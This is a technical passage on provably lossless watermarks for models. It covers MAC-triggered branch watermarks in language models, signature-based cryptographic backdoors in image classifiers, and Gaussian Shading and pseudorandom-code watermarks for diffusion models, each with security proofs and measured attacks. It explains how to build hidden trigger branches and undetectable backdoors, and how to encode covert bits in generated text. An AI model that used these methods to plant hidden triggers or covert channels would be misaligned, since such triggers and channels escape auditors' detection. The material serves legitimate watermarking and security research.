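A watermark that leaves a program's function exactly unchanged can be defeated by indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing its outputs. If two programs of the same length compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. A thief could therefore scramble the marked program, and the result would be indistinguishable from a scrambled copy of the unmarked original. The owner's check has to fail on the unmarked copy, so it would almost always fail on the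 thief's version too.

*Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2016) avoided the conflict by relaxing the requirement so that the marked program may differ from the original on a negligible fraction of inputs. This allowed the first scheme that resists every efficient attempt at removal. The scheme marks pseudorandom functions, keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

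For pictures and films, Hopper and colleagues had proposed a different kind of condition. They call a mark ρ-preserving if

Pr[d(O, O′) > ρ] is negligible,

where O is the original, O′ is the marked version, and d measures how different they look or sound. The mark may change every picture, provided the change almost never exceeds ρ. That tolerance does not shrink as keys get longer, so the condition does not imply losslessness.

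**Agreement on all but a negligible fraction of inputs** is the weakest of the three conditions relevant to models. Suppose a service gives the owner's name whenever a request ends with the phrase "property of Acme". The phrase has 16 characters, or 128 bits in a standard encoding, so only one in 2^128 bit strings at least that long ends with it. (For the fraction to be formally negligible, the phrase would have to grow with λ.) Anyone who guesses the phrase or learns it from a former employee can expose the mark with one request, which gives them an advantage close to 1.

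This condition is also a poor fit for language models because it counts all inputs equally. That is reasonable for cryptographic functions, whose inputs often look random, but sensible requests make up a vanishing fraction of all long strings of characters. A mark could spoil the answer to every long request in English and still meet the condition. Weighting inputs by how often users send them would solve this problem, but the fixed phrase would still pass if users almost never typed it.

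A better version applies to each input separately. *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (2024) calls a program's watermark "exact functionality preserving" if, for every mark and every input chosen in advance, the chance over random keys that the marked program answers differently is negligible. The fixed phrase fails this test because it is a trigger under every key.

Even this version doesn't cover a player who chooses inputs based on earlier answers. Suppose a marked pseudorandom function F changes its output only on the input z = F(0). Since F(0) looks random, an input chosen in advance has a negligible chance of being z. But a player can query 0, receive z, and then query z.

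**No efficient party can find an input that differs** is a stronger condition, which Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions*, call strong correctness. Let F be the original function and F̃ the marked one. An efficient adversary can query both, and can also submit programs to an oracle that reports whether they carry a mark. It then outputs an input x. The condition is that

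Pr[F(x) ≠ F̃(x)] is negligible.

The definition implies that the original and marked functions agree on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, since otherwise the adversary could find a difference by choosing an input at random. In the basic scheme of Quach and colleagues, the two functions differ at a single secret point, which the marking procedure takes from the function's key. Their proof shows that the adversary's queries reveal essentially nothing about this point.

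**Negligible advantage** is the condition in Definition 5. When the models are deterministic and the player can consult the baseline, it is exactly as strong as the requirement that nobody efficient can find a difference. Two short arguments show this:

- Suppose a player can tell the models apart. Their answers are identical until the player sends an input on which they differ. A searcher with access to both models can therefore run the player, try each of its queries on both, and output the first one that gets different answers. It succeeds with probability at least equal to the player's advantage.
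- Suppose a searcher finds a differing input with probability p. A player who can consult the baseline runs the searcher, sends the resulting input to the unknown model, and outputs 1 if the answer differs from the baseline's. It outputs 1 with probability p against the marked model and never against the baseline, so its advantage is p.

The second argument fails when the player cannot consult the baseline. In the example of the blurred digits, anyone with both models could find a difference almost immediately, but nobody can tell the marked model from a new model trained in the ordinary way. The table compares this mark with three others. The last column uses the same model as the baseline except where noted.

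| Mark | Changes a negligible fraction of inputs | Nobody efficient can find a change | Negligible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on 1% of inputs | no | no | no |
| Fixed phrase that an outsider has guessed | yes | no | no |
| Random λ-bit password that nobody has seen | yes | yes | yes |
| Labels on 128 blurred digits | yes | no | only if the baseline is ordinary training |

Negligible advantage is nevertheless the most widely applicable condition. It still makes sense when a model answers the same request differently each time, as most chatbots and image generators do. For such models, searching for an input on which the marked and unmarked models give different outputs would be meaningless, because even the unmarked model's outputs vary between runs.

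### What the definition leaves out

Definition 5 compares only answers, not response times. Zhao and colleagues measured the extra computing time that the trigger check requires. Computing an ordinary hash, a short digest of a message, took 0.0114 milliseconds. Checking a MAC took 1.2 times as long, and checking a signature with ECDSA, a common signature scheme, took about 65 times as long. In their design, the check runs while the model generates its answer, so it might not delay the reply.

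Suppose a MAC check did delay every reply, and response times also varied by about 10 milliseconds for other reasons. To detect the delay, the player would have to average more than 500,000 replies before the uncertainty in the average was as small as the delay, and would also need to know the unmarked service's average response time.

The definition does not limit the owner's computing costs either. At the measured speeds, checking a billion requests would take about 4 hours of processor time with a MAC and about 205 hours with ECDSA. Both are modest for a company that serves a large model. But a scheme that ran the whole model twice and discarded one answer would be just as lossless, although it would double the computing bill.

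Once the trigger oracle is gone or the ban is in place, the definition also sets no requirement on the quality of answers to triggers. In the simplest scheme, the owner's sentence replaces the model's answer, so if a person sent a trigger with a real question, the question would go unanswered. The concealed scheme still answers the question but favours certain words. A service could respond to triggers with an error message or something offensive and still be lossless, since users without the key have only a negligible chance of ever sending one.

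## How can a watermark be proved to meet the definition?

The branch watermark of Zhao and colleagues meets both repaired versions of Definition 5 if nobody can forge the tags of the MAC it uses. The proof works for any model that runs efficiently, because the watermark does not change the weights. Watermarks that owners train into a model have no comparable proof. As Zhao and colleagues point out, no reliable theory predicts how training on triggers will affect the model's other answers.

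### The branch watermark step by step

The scheme, called BranchWM, has two parts that hold the same key. The owner keeps one part private and uses it to make triggers and check evidence. The other part is inside the service, where it recognises triggers and produces the evidence.

1. The owner draws a random key k.
2. To make a trigger, the owner takes any prompt x, computes its tag σ = MAC_k(x), writes the tag as text and appends it to the prompt.
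3. The service passes every request to the model as usual. Meanwhile, a detector splits the request into an ending of fixed length, which might be a tag, and everything before it. It recomputes the tag of the earlier part with k and compares the result with the ending.
4. If the two differ, the service returns the model's answer unchanged. If they match, it returns the owner's evidence.
5. The owner checks whether the reply contains the evidence.

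The detector can recompute the tag of any prompt, so it doesn't need a list of triggers, and the owner can make as many triggers as there are prompts. Bellare and Rogaway's chapter *Message Authentication* describes recomputing the tag as the normal way to check a MAC. The owner's check must also fail on a service that carries the same watermark under a different random key, so that two owners who use BranchWM won't claim each other's models.

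A language model accepts text, so the owner has to convert the tag from a string of bits into tokens. In the simple version, the owner treats the tag as a whole number and writes it in a number system with one digit for each token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, the tag 473 would become tokens 3, 7 and 4, in that order, with the ones digit first. The detector would calculate 3 + 7 × 10 + 4 × 100 to recover 473.

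A real vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each token can carry log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. A 512-bit tag therefore needs 512/15.6 ≈ 32.8, or 33 tokens. These tokens look like nonsense, as in one published example where the prompt "Anna was filling her bird feeders" is followed by "any committees foo labour agreeable" and similar text.

The concealed version produces readable text. The owner has a language model continue the prompt, choosing the first token freely. For each bit of the tag, the owner then uses the previous token and a key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, and the model must choose its next token from the half that stands for that bit. The detector repeats the divisions to recover the bits. For the prompt about Anna's bird feeders, the model writes a short story about a bird that flies in, looks at her and leaves. The text must be long because each token carries only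 one bit. A 512-bit tag takes 513 tokens, including the first, so Zhao and colleagues recommend their examples only for services that accept long texts.

The service can conceal the evidence in a similar way. It computes a second MAC from the trigger's tag. For each token of the reply, it uses this MAC and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into groups and select a few bits of the owner's copyright message, then raises the scores of the tokens in the group those bits indicate. The owner can recompute the divisions and so recover the message from the finished text.

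For images, the owner computes the tag from pixel data that excludes the least significant bits where the tag is stored. If the tag were computed from those bits too, writing it into the image would change the message it authenticates.

### Identical until someone sends a trigger

Zhao and colleagues prove that anyone who makes a trigger without the key has forged a tag, and they treat this as proof that the watermark is lossless. However, Definition 5 is about telling two services apart, so the proof must also show how the difficulty of forgery limits the distinguishing advantage. They omit this step, but a standard argument supplies it.

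Think of each service as a short program that handles one request at a time:

1. Compute the model's answer.
2. Split the request and recompute the tag. If the tags match, set a flag called "bad".
3. If the tags match, replace the answer with the evidence.

The marked service carries out all three steps, while the baseline carries out only the first. We can add the second step to the baseline without changing its answers, because the baseline ignores the flag. The two programs then differ only in what they do after setting the flag. Bellare and Rogaway, in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, call such programs "identical-until-bad". They prove that nobody can distinguish them with an advantage greater than the probability of setting the flag.

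The proof takes only a few lines in the form given by Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*. Let the player face both services with the same key and the same random choices, including any that the model makes when it picks its words. Until the player sends a trigger, it receives the same answers from both and so makes the same next move. Let F be the event that it sends a trigger at some point, W the event that it outputs 1 against the marked service, and U the event that it outputs 1 against the baseline. If F does not happen, W and U either both happen or both fail to happen, so

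Pr[W and not F] = Pr[U and not F].

Now split each player's probability of outputting 1 into the part with F and the part without it. The parts without F cancel:

| Pr[W] − Pr[U] | = | Pr[W and F] − Pr[U and F] | ≤ Pr[F].

The last step holds because both remaining probabilities lie between 0 and Pr[F]. The left-hand side is the distinguishing advantage, so a player who sends a trigger in 3 rounds out of 100 has an advantage of at most 0.03, whatever the player does in the other 97.

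The argument never mentions what the evidence looks like, so the simple and concealed versions are equally lossless.

### A trigger is a forged tag

It remains to show that Pr[F] is negligible. Suppose an efficient player sends at most q requests to the service and has a noticeable chance of including a trigger. We can turn this player into a forger, who may request tags for messages of its choice but does not know the key:

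1. The forger picks a random number i between 1 and q and starts the player.
2. When the player sends a request to the service, the forger runs the model and returns its answer.
3. If the player may use the trigger oracle, the forger requests the tag for the player's prompt and writes it as text.
4. At the player's i-th request to the service, the forger stops. It outputs the prompt and the tag contained in that request.

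The forger's imitation of the baseline is perfect, since the baseline always returns the model's own answer. If the player sends a trigger, there is at least a one-in-q chance that the forger has picked the right request. It then holds a valid tag for a prompt whose tag it never requested, because the rules forbid requests built on prompts that the player has given to the oracle. If ε is the greatest probability with which an efficient forger can succeed, then

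advantage ≤ Pr[F] ≤ q × ε.

For a secure MAC, ε and therefore qε are negligible, so the watermark is lossless. The same proof works without the oracle if the third step is removed. If there is an oracle but no ban, the proof fails at the last step, because a tag that the forger requested does not count as a forgery.

The forger has to run the model up to q times, so the proof requires a model that runs efficiently. It also requires a key that is independent of the model. If the owner derived k from the weights, for example, a forger able to run the model would already have information about the key.

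The factor q appears because the service checks a tag on every request, while Zhao and colleagues define a secure MAC against a forger who gets only one attempt. *The Power of Verification Queries in Message Authentication and Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare, Goldreich and Mityagin, 2004) showed that a scheme can be secure against one attempt and insecure against many. The two kinds of security are equivalent if the scheme is strongly unforgeable, which means that an attacker cannot even find a new tag for a message that already has one.

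The ban removes this difficulty because the player may not try new tags on prompts it gave to the oracle. Even if the ban covered only exact texts, the simple version would be safe with an ordinary MAC, because the detector recomputes the tag and so each prompt has exactly one valid tag. Bellare and colleagues confirm the equivalence for HMAC, the common design that Zhao and colleagues use.

The idea of a branch that only an unforgeable code can activate comes from Goldwasser and colleagues. Their altered model h̃ reads each input as three parts, a message w, a single bit y and a possible signature σ:

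h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The holder of the private key controls the model's output by choosing y. Such a branch can be proved undetectable for any training procedure if strongly unforgeable signatures exist. These signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all of cryptography needs this assumption, so a lossless black-box watermark requires very little beyond it.

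### What the "unaccessible trigger" adds

Zhao and colleagues place another notion between the MAC and the watermark, that of the "unaccessible" trigger. The definition compares an adversary in two situations. In the "real" one, it can query the service and the trigger oracle, and in the "ideal" one it can query only the service. In both, it tries to produce a trigger for a prompt that it has not given to the oracle. The condition is

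| Pr[success in the real situation] − Pr[success in the ideal situation] | ≤ ε(λ).

Under this condition, examples of triggers are of almost no help in making new ones, but making triggers may still be easy. If a broken detector accepts every request, an adversary succeeds with probability 1 with or without examples, so the difference is 0 and the condition holds. Yet every customer receives the owner's name instead of an answer, so the condition does not imply losslessness.

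The comparison makes more sense in its original setting than for a MAC, which has no natural weaknesses to allow for. Goldwasser and colleagues count any small change that flips a classifier's output as a success for the adversary, and ordinary classifiers already have many such weaknesses. A definition that required the adversary to fail outright might be impossible to meet, so they ask only that examples of backdoored inputs give the adversary no extra help.

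The fix is to require that the probability of success in the real situation is itself negligible. Zhao and colleagues seem to have meant this, judging by how they introduce the formula, and a secure MAC satisfies it. The broken detector and the checksum described earlier both fail this condition.

With that correction, the notion separates the proof into two independent parts. The first shows that a given kind of trigger is unaccessible, and the second shows that any branch with unaccessible triggers is lossless. A designer who replaces the MAC with a signature has to redo only the first part.

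### How small is negligible?

To put a number on Pr[F], assume that the MAC behaves like a function that gives each message an independent random tag of n bits. As with guessing a random string, q requests then include a trigger with probability at most q/2^n. A real MAC is not random, so the full limit is

advantage ≤ q/2^n + δ,

where δ is the greatest advantage with which an efficient algorithm can tell the MAC from such a random function. No known attack on HMAC with a modern hash function makes δ noticeable. The table gives the first term for a trillion requests, about what a service would receive if it answered a billion a day for nearly three years. It also shows how long the triggers would be.

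| Tag length | Chance per request | Over a trillion requests | Tokens, simple version | Tokens, concealed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2.3 × 10^−10 | about 233 accidental triggers expected | 3 | 33 |
| 128 bits | 2.9 × 10^−39 | chance of 2.9 × 10^−27 | 9 | 129 |
| 512 bits | 7.5 × 10^−155 | chance of 7.5 × 10^−143 | 33 | 513 |

A 32-bit tag is too short. At least one accidental trigger would be practically certain, and even a player who sent only a billion random requests would have about a 21% chance of finding one. A longer key doesn't help, because the player is guessing the tag. For the advantage to be negligible in the formal sense, both the tag and the key have to grow with the security parameter.

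At 128 bits, the risk is already far smaller than that of a hardware fault producing the owner's sentence. Zhao and colleagues use 512-bit tags because their hash function outputs 512 bits, but an owner can keep only the first 128 bits of an HMAC tag. This would shorten the concealed trigger from 513 tokens to 129 with no practical loss of security, and greatly ease the researchers' concern about short inputs.

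The key must still be long enough to withstand a search. Someone who has logged one trigger can try keys on their own computer, without sending anything to the service, until one reproduces the trigger's tag. The 1,024-bit key that Zhao and colleagues tested is long enough to prevent this.

### Why a MAC rather than a hash or a signature?

Zhao and colleagues compared HMAC with a plain hash function and two signature schemes, ECDSA and FALCON. FALCON is newer and designed to resist quantum computers. The times below follow from their measurements, and the last column assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

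| Method | Time per check | Length of tag or signature | Tokens, simple version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 (hash) | 0.0114 ms | 512 bits | 33 |
| HMAC with SHA-512 | 0.0137 ms | 512 bits | 33 |
| FALCON-512 | 0.060 ms | 5,520 bits | 354 |
| ECDSA | 0.74 ms | 326 bits | 21 |

The hash is the fastest, but it has no key. A player who knows how the watermark works could compute the hash of any prompt, append it and trigger the evidence. The scheme would be secure only if the hash function stayed secret, but the guessing game assumes that the player knows everything except the key.

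FALCON takes only about five times as long as the hash, but its signatures are too long for a text prompt. In the concealed version, one trigger would be more than 5,500 tokens long. ECDSA produces shorter triggers than the full HMAC tag, but it is slow.

That objection is weaker than Zhao and colleagues suggest when they say signatures require too much computation for real use. A large language model often takes seconds to answer, so a check that takes less than a millisecond hardly matters. The better reason to choose a MAC is that BranchWM assumes no outsider can read the service's code, so there is no use for a signature's main advantage, which is keeping the secret key out of that code.

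### Can a trigger get garbled on the way?

The owner makes the trigger as a sequence of tokens but sends it as text, and the service does not always split that text back into the same tokens. For example, a model may produce " no" and then "body", but a tokeniser given the finished text encodes " nobody" as one token (Yan and Murawaki, 2025, *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*).

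They generated 1,000 texts for each of three models at several lengths, and measured how often the tokens changed:

| Length in tokens | Llama-2-7b (English) | Swallow-7b (Japanese) | Qwen2.5-7b (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Typically less than half a percent of tokens change, but a longer text is more likely to contain a change. On two of these models, a concealed trigger of 513 tokens would probably fail more often than it worked. One merged token removes a bit and moves every later bit forward by one place, and a MAC check rejects a nearly correct tag.

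The simple version has shorter triggers, but its tokens are effectively random, and unlikely tokens seem to change how the text divides into tokens more often. Yan and Murawaki found that 1.5% of the 64 most likely candidates at each step for Llama-2-7b would change the division, although these made up less than 0.2% of the probability. If random tokens did so 1.5% of the time, about 39% of 33-token triggers would fail. The true figure could be higher, since tokens chosen at random from the whole vocabulary can include fragments of characters and markers for the start or end of a text.

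The published procedure for the simple version has another small fault. It stops writing digits when the remaining number reaches zero, so about one 512-bit tag in 5,800 produces 32 tokens or fewer. A detector that always reads the last 33 tokens would then include part of the prompt and reject the trigger. The owner can prevent this by padding the tag to 33 tokens.

None of these faults makes the watermark less lossless. A garbled trigger is an ordinary request, and the service answers it with the unaltered model. The faults harm the owner, because a marked service can appear unmarked. The correctness proof in Zhao and colleagues excludes triggers that an attacker distorts, but it does not cover damage from the tokeniser.

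The easiest solution is for the owner to run the detector on each trigger before sending it, and to start again with a new prompt or continuation if detection fails. At the 53% failure rate for 400 tokens, this would take about two attempts on average. For the simple version, the owner could also write the tag in hexadecimal, which takes 128 ordinary characters for 512 bits or 32 for 128 bits. The detector could then read the characters instead of the tokens.

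Another approach prevents the problem during generation. At each step, Yan and Murawaki's method removes every candidate token that would not survive conversion to text and back. About 10% of random 128-bit messages hidden in Llama-2-7b's text were recovered incorrectly without this method, and none were with it. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) uses a similar step-by-step check for a watermark that also carries one bit per token.

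Janas and colleagues also tolerate up to 17 wrong bits by spreading a 24-bit message over 127 tokens. But their detector compares the text with a stored list of all possible messages, which takes 256 megabytes for 24-bit messages and 64 gigabytes for 32-bit ones. A list for 128-bit tags would be too large to store, so a MAC-based trigger needs either unaltered text or a different error-correcting code.

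### The same construction for image classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a signature-based version for image classifiers. They took 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as triggers and resized them to fit the classifier. They gave each image an arbitrary label by computing its MAC and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of classes. The owner then signed each image with Dilithium2, another scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

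An auditor sends the classifier an image together with its signature. A separate verifier checks the signature and, if it is valid, replaces the classifier's answer with the assigned label. Otherwise the classifier's own answer goes through. With ResNet-18, a standard image network, the results were:

| Data | Test accuracy, unmarked | Test accuracy, marked | Trigger labels matched with valid signatures | Trigger labels matched without them |
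|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 92.26% | 100% | 14% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 80.11% | 100% | 0% |

Without valid signatures, the classifier matched the assigned labels about as often as chance (10% with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand). An unrelated ten-class model has a 10^−100 probability of matching all 100 random labels.

The unchanged test accuracy is expected. The test images had no valid signatures, so the original classifier labelled all of them. The accuracy figures confirm that the program works as designed, but the evidence that the watermark is lossless comes from the proof.

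The published proof by Ngo and colleagues has the same gap as that of Zhao and colleagues. It relies on the claim that anyone without the private key always receives the classifier's own answer, so the marked and unmarked models look the same. That claim is slightly too strong, because someone might forge a signature. The two models are identical until that happens, so the advantage is at most the probability of a forgery. The baseline must also accept a signature with each image and ignore it. Otherwise, the input form would reveal which service is marked.

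Images have more room for a code than prompts do, but the room is limited. In a related experiment on backdoor attacks, Ngo and colleagues hid the signature in the least significant bits of the picture. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, enough for a 512-bit signature but not for Dilithium2's roughly 19,000 bits. An ImageNet picture could hold the longer signature, but extracting it took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18. Checking for a signature can therefore take most of the running time of a small classifier, even if the same check would add almost nothing to that of a large language model.

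## What does losslessness mean when the model's outputs are random?

The evidence for a branch watermark appears only on inputs that outsiders cannot find. The owner of a model that generates text or pictures can also watermark it another way, because such a model uses random numbers to choose among many possible outputs. The owner can replace those numbers with ones that depend on a key but look just as random to everyone else, so that every output can carry the mark.

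Even unmarked outputs vary, so the player in the guessing game has to compare two distributions, looking for a difference in how often each picture or combination of pictures appears.

### Why replacing the random numbers is enough

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, treats a generator as an algorithm, Generate, that turns a prompt x and random bits r into an output. The watermark replaces r with keyed bits m and does not change Generate.

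Suppose a player A can tell the marked outputs from the ordinary ones. Then we can use A to tell the bits apart:

1. Take a string of bits that is either m or r.
2. Run Generate on the prompt and this string.
3. Give the output to A and repeat A's guess.

This procedure has exactly the same advantage as A, so

| Pr[A(Generate(x, m)) = 1] − Pr[A(Generate(x, r)) = 1] | ≤ δ,

where δ is the greatest advantage with which an efficient algorithm can tell m from r. If δ is negligible, the watermark is lossless. The argument holds for any generator that runs efficiently, however little anyone understands about the network inside it.

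The method needs random choices to replace, so it cannot mark the output of a chatbot that always picks the most likely word. The mark must also be added before the output is finished. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, point out that anyone can tell a fixed image from a modified copy of it, so a mark added afterwards cannot be undetectable without further assumptions.

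### Gaussian Shading step by step

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, starts from an array of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 random numbers. Each comes from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A neural network removes noise from the array in about 50 steps, guided by the prompt, and a decoder turns the result into a picture.

An earlier watermark, Tree-Ring, forces a fixed pattern of rings into this starting noise. The noise is then no longer Gaussian, which can affect the pictures. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, keep the Gaussian distribution by choosing only which part of the curve each number comes from:

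1. The owner picks a mark of 256 bits, such as a customer number, and copies it 64 times to get one bit for each of the 16,384 coordinates.
2. The owner encrypts these bits with ChaCha20, a standard stream cipher. The cipher expands a short key into a long stream of random-looking bits, and the owner flips each bit of the mark wherever the stream has a 1.
3. Each encrypted bit chooses a half of the bell curve. A 0 means that the coordinate will be negative and a 1 means that it will be positive. The generator draws the exact value at random from that half.
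4. Stable Diffusion makes the picture from this noise as usual.

The third step uses a short formula. Let i be the encrypted bit, u a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and ppf the function that returns the point on the bell curve below which a given share of the distribution lies. The coordinate is

z = ppf((u + i)/2).

If u = 0.5, a 0 gives ppf(0.25) ≈ −0.67 and a 1 gives ppf(0.75) ≈ 0.67. The general version gives l bits to each coordinate and cuts the curve into 2^l slices of equal probability. Within its slice, z has density 2^l f(z), where f is the Gaussian density. If the encrypted bits are uniformly random, each slice comes up with probability 1/2^l, and the two factors cancel:

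p(z) = 2^l f(z) × 1/2^l = f(z).

To read the mark, the owner runs the diffusion process backwards from the picture to estimate the starting noise. The signs of the noise values give the encrypted bits, which the owner decrypts with the key stream. A majority vote among the 64 copies then determines each bit of the mark. On undamaged pictures, this recovered 99.99% of the bits.

### A definition from steganography

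Yang and colleagues took their definition of losslessness from steganography, the practice of hiding a message so that nobody notices it. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn defined steganographic security with a game in which an observer, who may choose the hidden text, tries to tell messages that contain it from ordinary ones. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) describes undetectability, the corresponding requirement for watermarks, as identical to steganographic secrecy.

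In the version for images, X is an ordinary picture, X^s is a marked one, ρ is the security parameter and negl(ρ) is a negligible quantity. A watermark is performance-lossless "under chosen watermark tests" if, for every polynomial-time tester A,

| Pr[A(X^s) = 1] − Pr[A(X) = 1] | < negl(ρ).

The tester may choose the mark. This is sensible because a customer may well know the number the owner assigned to them. The secrecy therefore has to come from the key alone.

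The proof applies the three-step argument to the cipher. Suppose a tester distinguishes watermarked pictures from ordinary ones with advantage δ. An attacker on ChaCha20 receives a string that is either the encrypted mark or truly random bits. The attacker uses the string to choose which half of the bell curve each noise value is drawn from, generates a picture from that noise, and repeats the tester's guess. The encrypted mark produces a watermarked picture and truly random bits produce an ordinary one, so the attacker has the same advantage δ against the cipher. If ChaCha20 is secure, δ must be negligible.

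### What happens with the second picture

In this definition, the tester sees one image. Gunn and colleagues object that the proof therefore covers only the distribution of a single image, while a real service makes many images with one key.

A stream cipher is secure only if each message uses a new part of the key stream. If the owner encrypts the same mark with the same part of the stream again, the 16,384 encrypted bits are identical, and so are the signs of all 16,384 coordinates. Two independent pictures would match in about 8,192 signs, with a standard deviation of 64.

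A player can check this by running the diffusion backwards, with the same model or a similar one. Suppose this recovers each sign correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two recovered signs then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which gives about 13,435 agreements. That is 82 standard deviations above the expected number. Even if only 60% of the signs are right, the excess is about five standard deviations.

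Giving each customer a different mark doesn't solve the problem. When two pictures share a key stream, comparing them cancels the stream and leaves the difference between the two marks, which is the classic weakness of reusing a key stream. Each bit of the mark controls 64 signs, so the pictures agree on all 64 or on none.

A player can also detect the repetition without reconstructing the noise. Gunn and colleagues trained an image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures, and it sorted new pictures perfectly. Users might notice the repetition too, because they often generate several pictures from one prompt and keep the best. Under a fixed key, these pictures resemble one another more than unmarked ones do. LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, fell from 0.757 without the mark to 0.650 with it.

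The original paper's quality tests did not reveal this. The tests used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two collections of pictures (lower is better). The FID was 25.20 with the mark and 25.23 without it, a difference well within chance. According to Gunn and colleagues, the published code appears to have drawn a new key for every picture. When they used one key throughout, the mark raised the FID from 63.5 to 69.9 on one set of prompts and from 76.4 to 77.9 on another.

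Such scores can fail to reveal the problem even with a fixed key. *Gaussian Shading++* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, fixed the key stream and measured an FID of 25.15, again too close to the 25.23 measured without a watermark to count as a difference. But when it tested 80,000 arrays of starting noise directly, the fixed-key version failed all five statistical tests of whether the numbers were Gaussian.

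The owner could use a new key stream for each picture, which would make the original proof sufficient. But the detector would then have to identify the stream used for the picture being checked. A service that had made a million pictures might have to try a million streams. If an unrelated photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any one stream, it has about a 63% chance of matching at least one of them, so the owner would also need a stricter threshold.

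### Codes that look random

A pseudorandom error-correcting code (PRC) removes the need to keep track of key streams. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage, but the redundancy forms a pattern that an outsider can usually spot. In a PRC, only someone with the key can see the pattern. Any polynomial number of codewords together look like independent random strings to everyone else, but the key holder can still recognise a codeword after a constant fraction of its bits has changed.

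Christ and Gunn's main construction hides parity checks. Each check names a few positions, say 5, 90 and 1,204, whose bits should add up to an even number. The list of checks is the secret key. To make a codeword, the owner draws a random string that satisfies every check and then flips a small share of its bits at random. (The full scheme also adds a fixed random string, which the detector removes.)

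The detector counts how many checks fail. Suppose each check covers three bits and each bit has flipped with probability 0.1. A check fails when one or all three of its bits have flipped, which happens with probability

3 × 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.1³ = 0.244.

Each check fails half the time in an unrelated string, so about 500 out of 1,000 checks fail, compared with about 244 for a codeword. Without the deliberate flips, an outsider with enough codewords could work out the secret checks using ordinary linear algebra.

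The security proof rests on the difficulty of two problems:

- **Learning parity with noise (LPN)** asks an attacker to tell random bits from the answers to many linear equations when some of the answers are wrong.
- **Planted XOR** asks an attacker to notice that someone has hidden short parity relations in a large random table of bits.

A stronger form of the first assumption is enough on its own, and so is the ordinary form combined with the second assumption. Both options rely on more specialised assumptions than the branch watermark, which needs only one-way functions.

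Gunn and colleagues applied the code to Stable Diffusion. For every picture, the owner draws a new codeword c of +1s and −1s and a new array y of Gaussian numbers, then sets each coordinate to z_i = c_i |y_i|. The mark is in the signs, while the magnitudes are those of ordinary Gaussian noise. Because any number of codewords together look random, the pictures together look like unmarked ones. Their theorem shows that the player's advantage is negligible even if it chooses its queries adaptively and makes as many as it can in polynomial time.

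The measurements agree with the theorem. The FID was 63.7 with the watermark and 63.5 without it, and the variety of pictures from one prompt was unchanged. The classifier had recognised every other watermark tested, but with this one it memorised its training pictures and did no better than chance on new ones.

However, the theorem requires the number of bits in each check to grow with the length of the code. The experiments used only three, and Gunn and colleagues warn against relying on their settings where undetectability is critical. A rough calculation supports the warning. Suppose a player collects 2,000 pictures made with one key and recovers each codeword bit correctly 80% of the time. The parity of a real check would come out one way about 61% of the time, which is almost ten standard deviations from an even split. Among the roughly 7.3 × 10^11 possible triples of the 16,384 coordinates,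 chance alone would produce deviations of only about seven or eight standard deviations. Testing every triple would take about 1.5 × 10^15 single-bit operations, which an ordinary computer could manage.

Checks on seven bits would raise the number of combinations to about 2^86. But they would give the owner a much weaker signal, because each check would come out right only 51.4% of the time instead of 61%. The owner therefore has to trade undetectability against the ability to read the watermark in damaged pictures.

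### A new seed in every picture

Gaussian Shading++ combines the two methods. Half of the starting noise carries a random seed in a PRC. The other half carries the mark as in Gaussian Shading, with a key stream that the generator computes from the seed and a secret key. The detector recovers the seed, then uses it to rebuild the stream. The owner keeps a single key, but each picture gets its own stream.

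Yang and colleagues prove this version lossless for many pictures by replacing one component at a time with true randomness:

1. They replace the hash of the seed and the secret key with random bits. This step treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are random and unrelated.
2. They replace the PRC codeword with random bits, assuming LPN and, if necessary, planted XOR.
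3. They replace the key stream with random bits, assuming that the generator of the stream is secure.

The result is a uniformly random string. A player's advantage in distinguishing the two ends of the chain is at most the sum of its advantages for the individual steps, so a player that can distinguish the ends can also distinguish some neighbouring pair.

In the proof, the seed's length can grow with the security parameter, but the experiments used 32-bit seeds. As in the birthday problem, a repeated seed becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 pictures. Among a million pictures, about 116 pairs would share a seed. Two such pictures with the same mark would have the same 8,192 signs in the second half of the noise. A 128-bit seed would make the chance of a repeat negligible, but a longer seed is harder to recover from a damaged picture.

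Yang and colleagues also criticise the watermark of Gunn and colleagues because part of the string inside each codeword stays fixed. They suspect this is why it scored lower on two of the five tests for Gaussian noise. The evidence is weak, since the watermark passed both tests with p = 0.071, and true Gaussian noise would score that low about 7% of the time. The fixed part is also a limited concern in theory, because adding a fixed pattern to a string that looks random leaves it looking random. It would be a problem only if the part that changes were too short.

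### The same question for text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. If the owner replaces the random draw with one determined by a key, the text can carry a watermark without making any token more likely overall.

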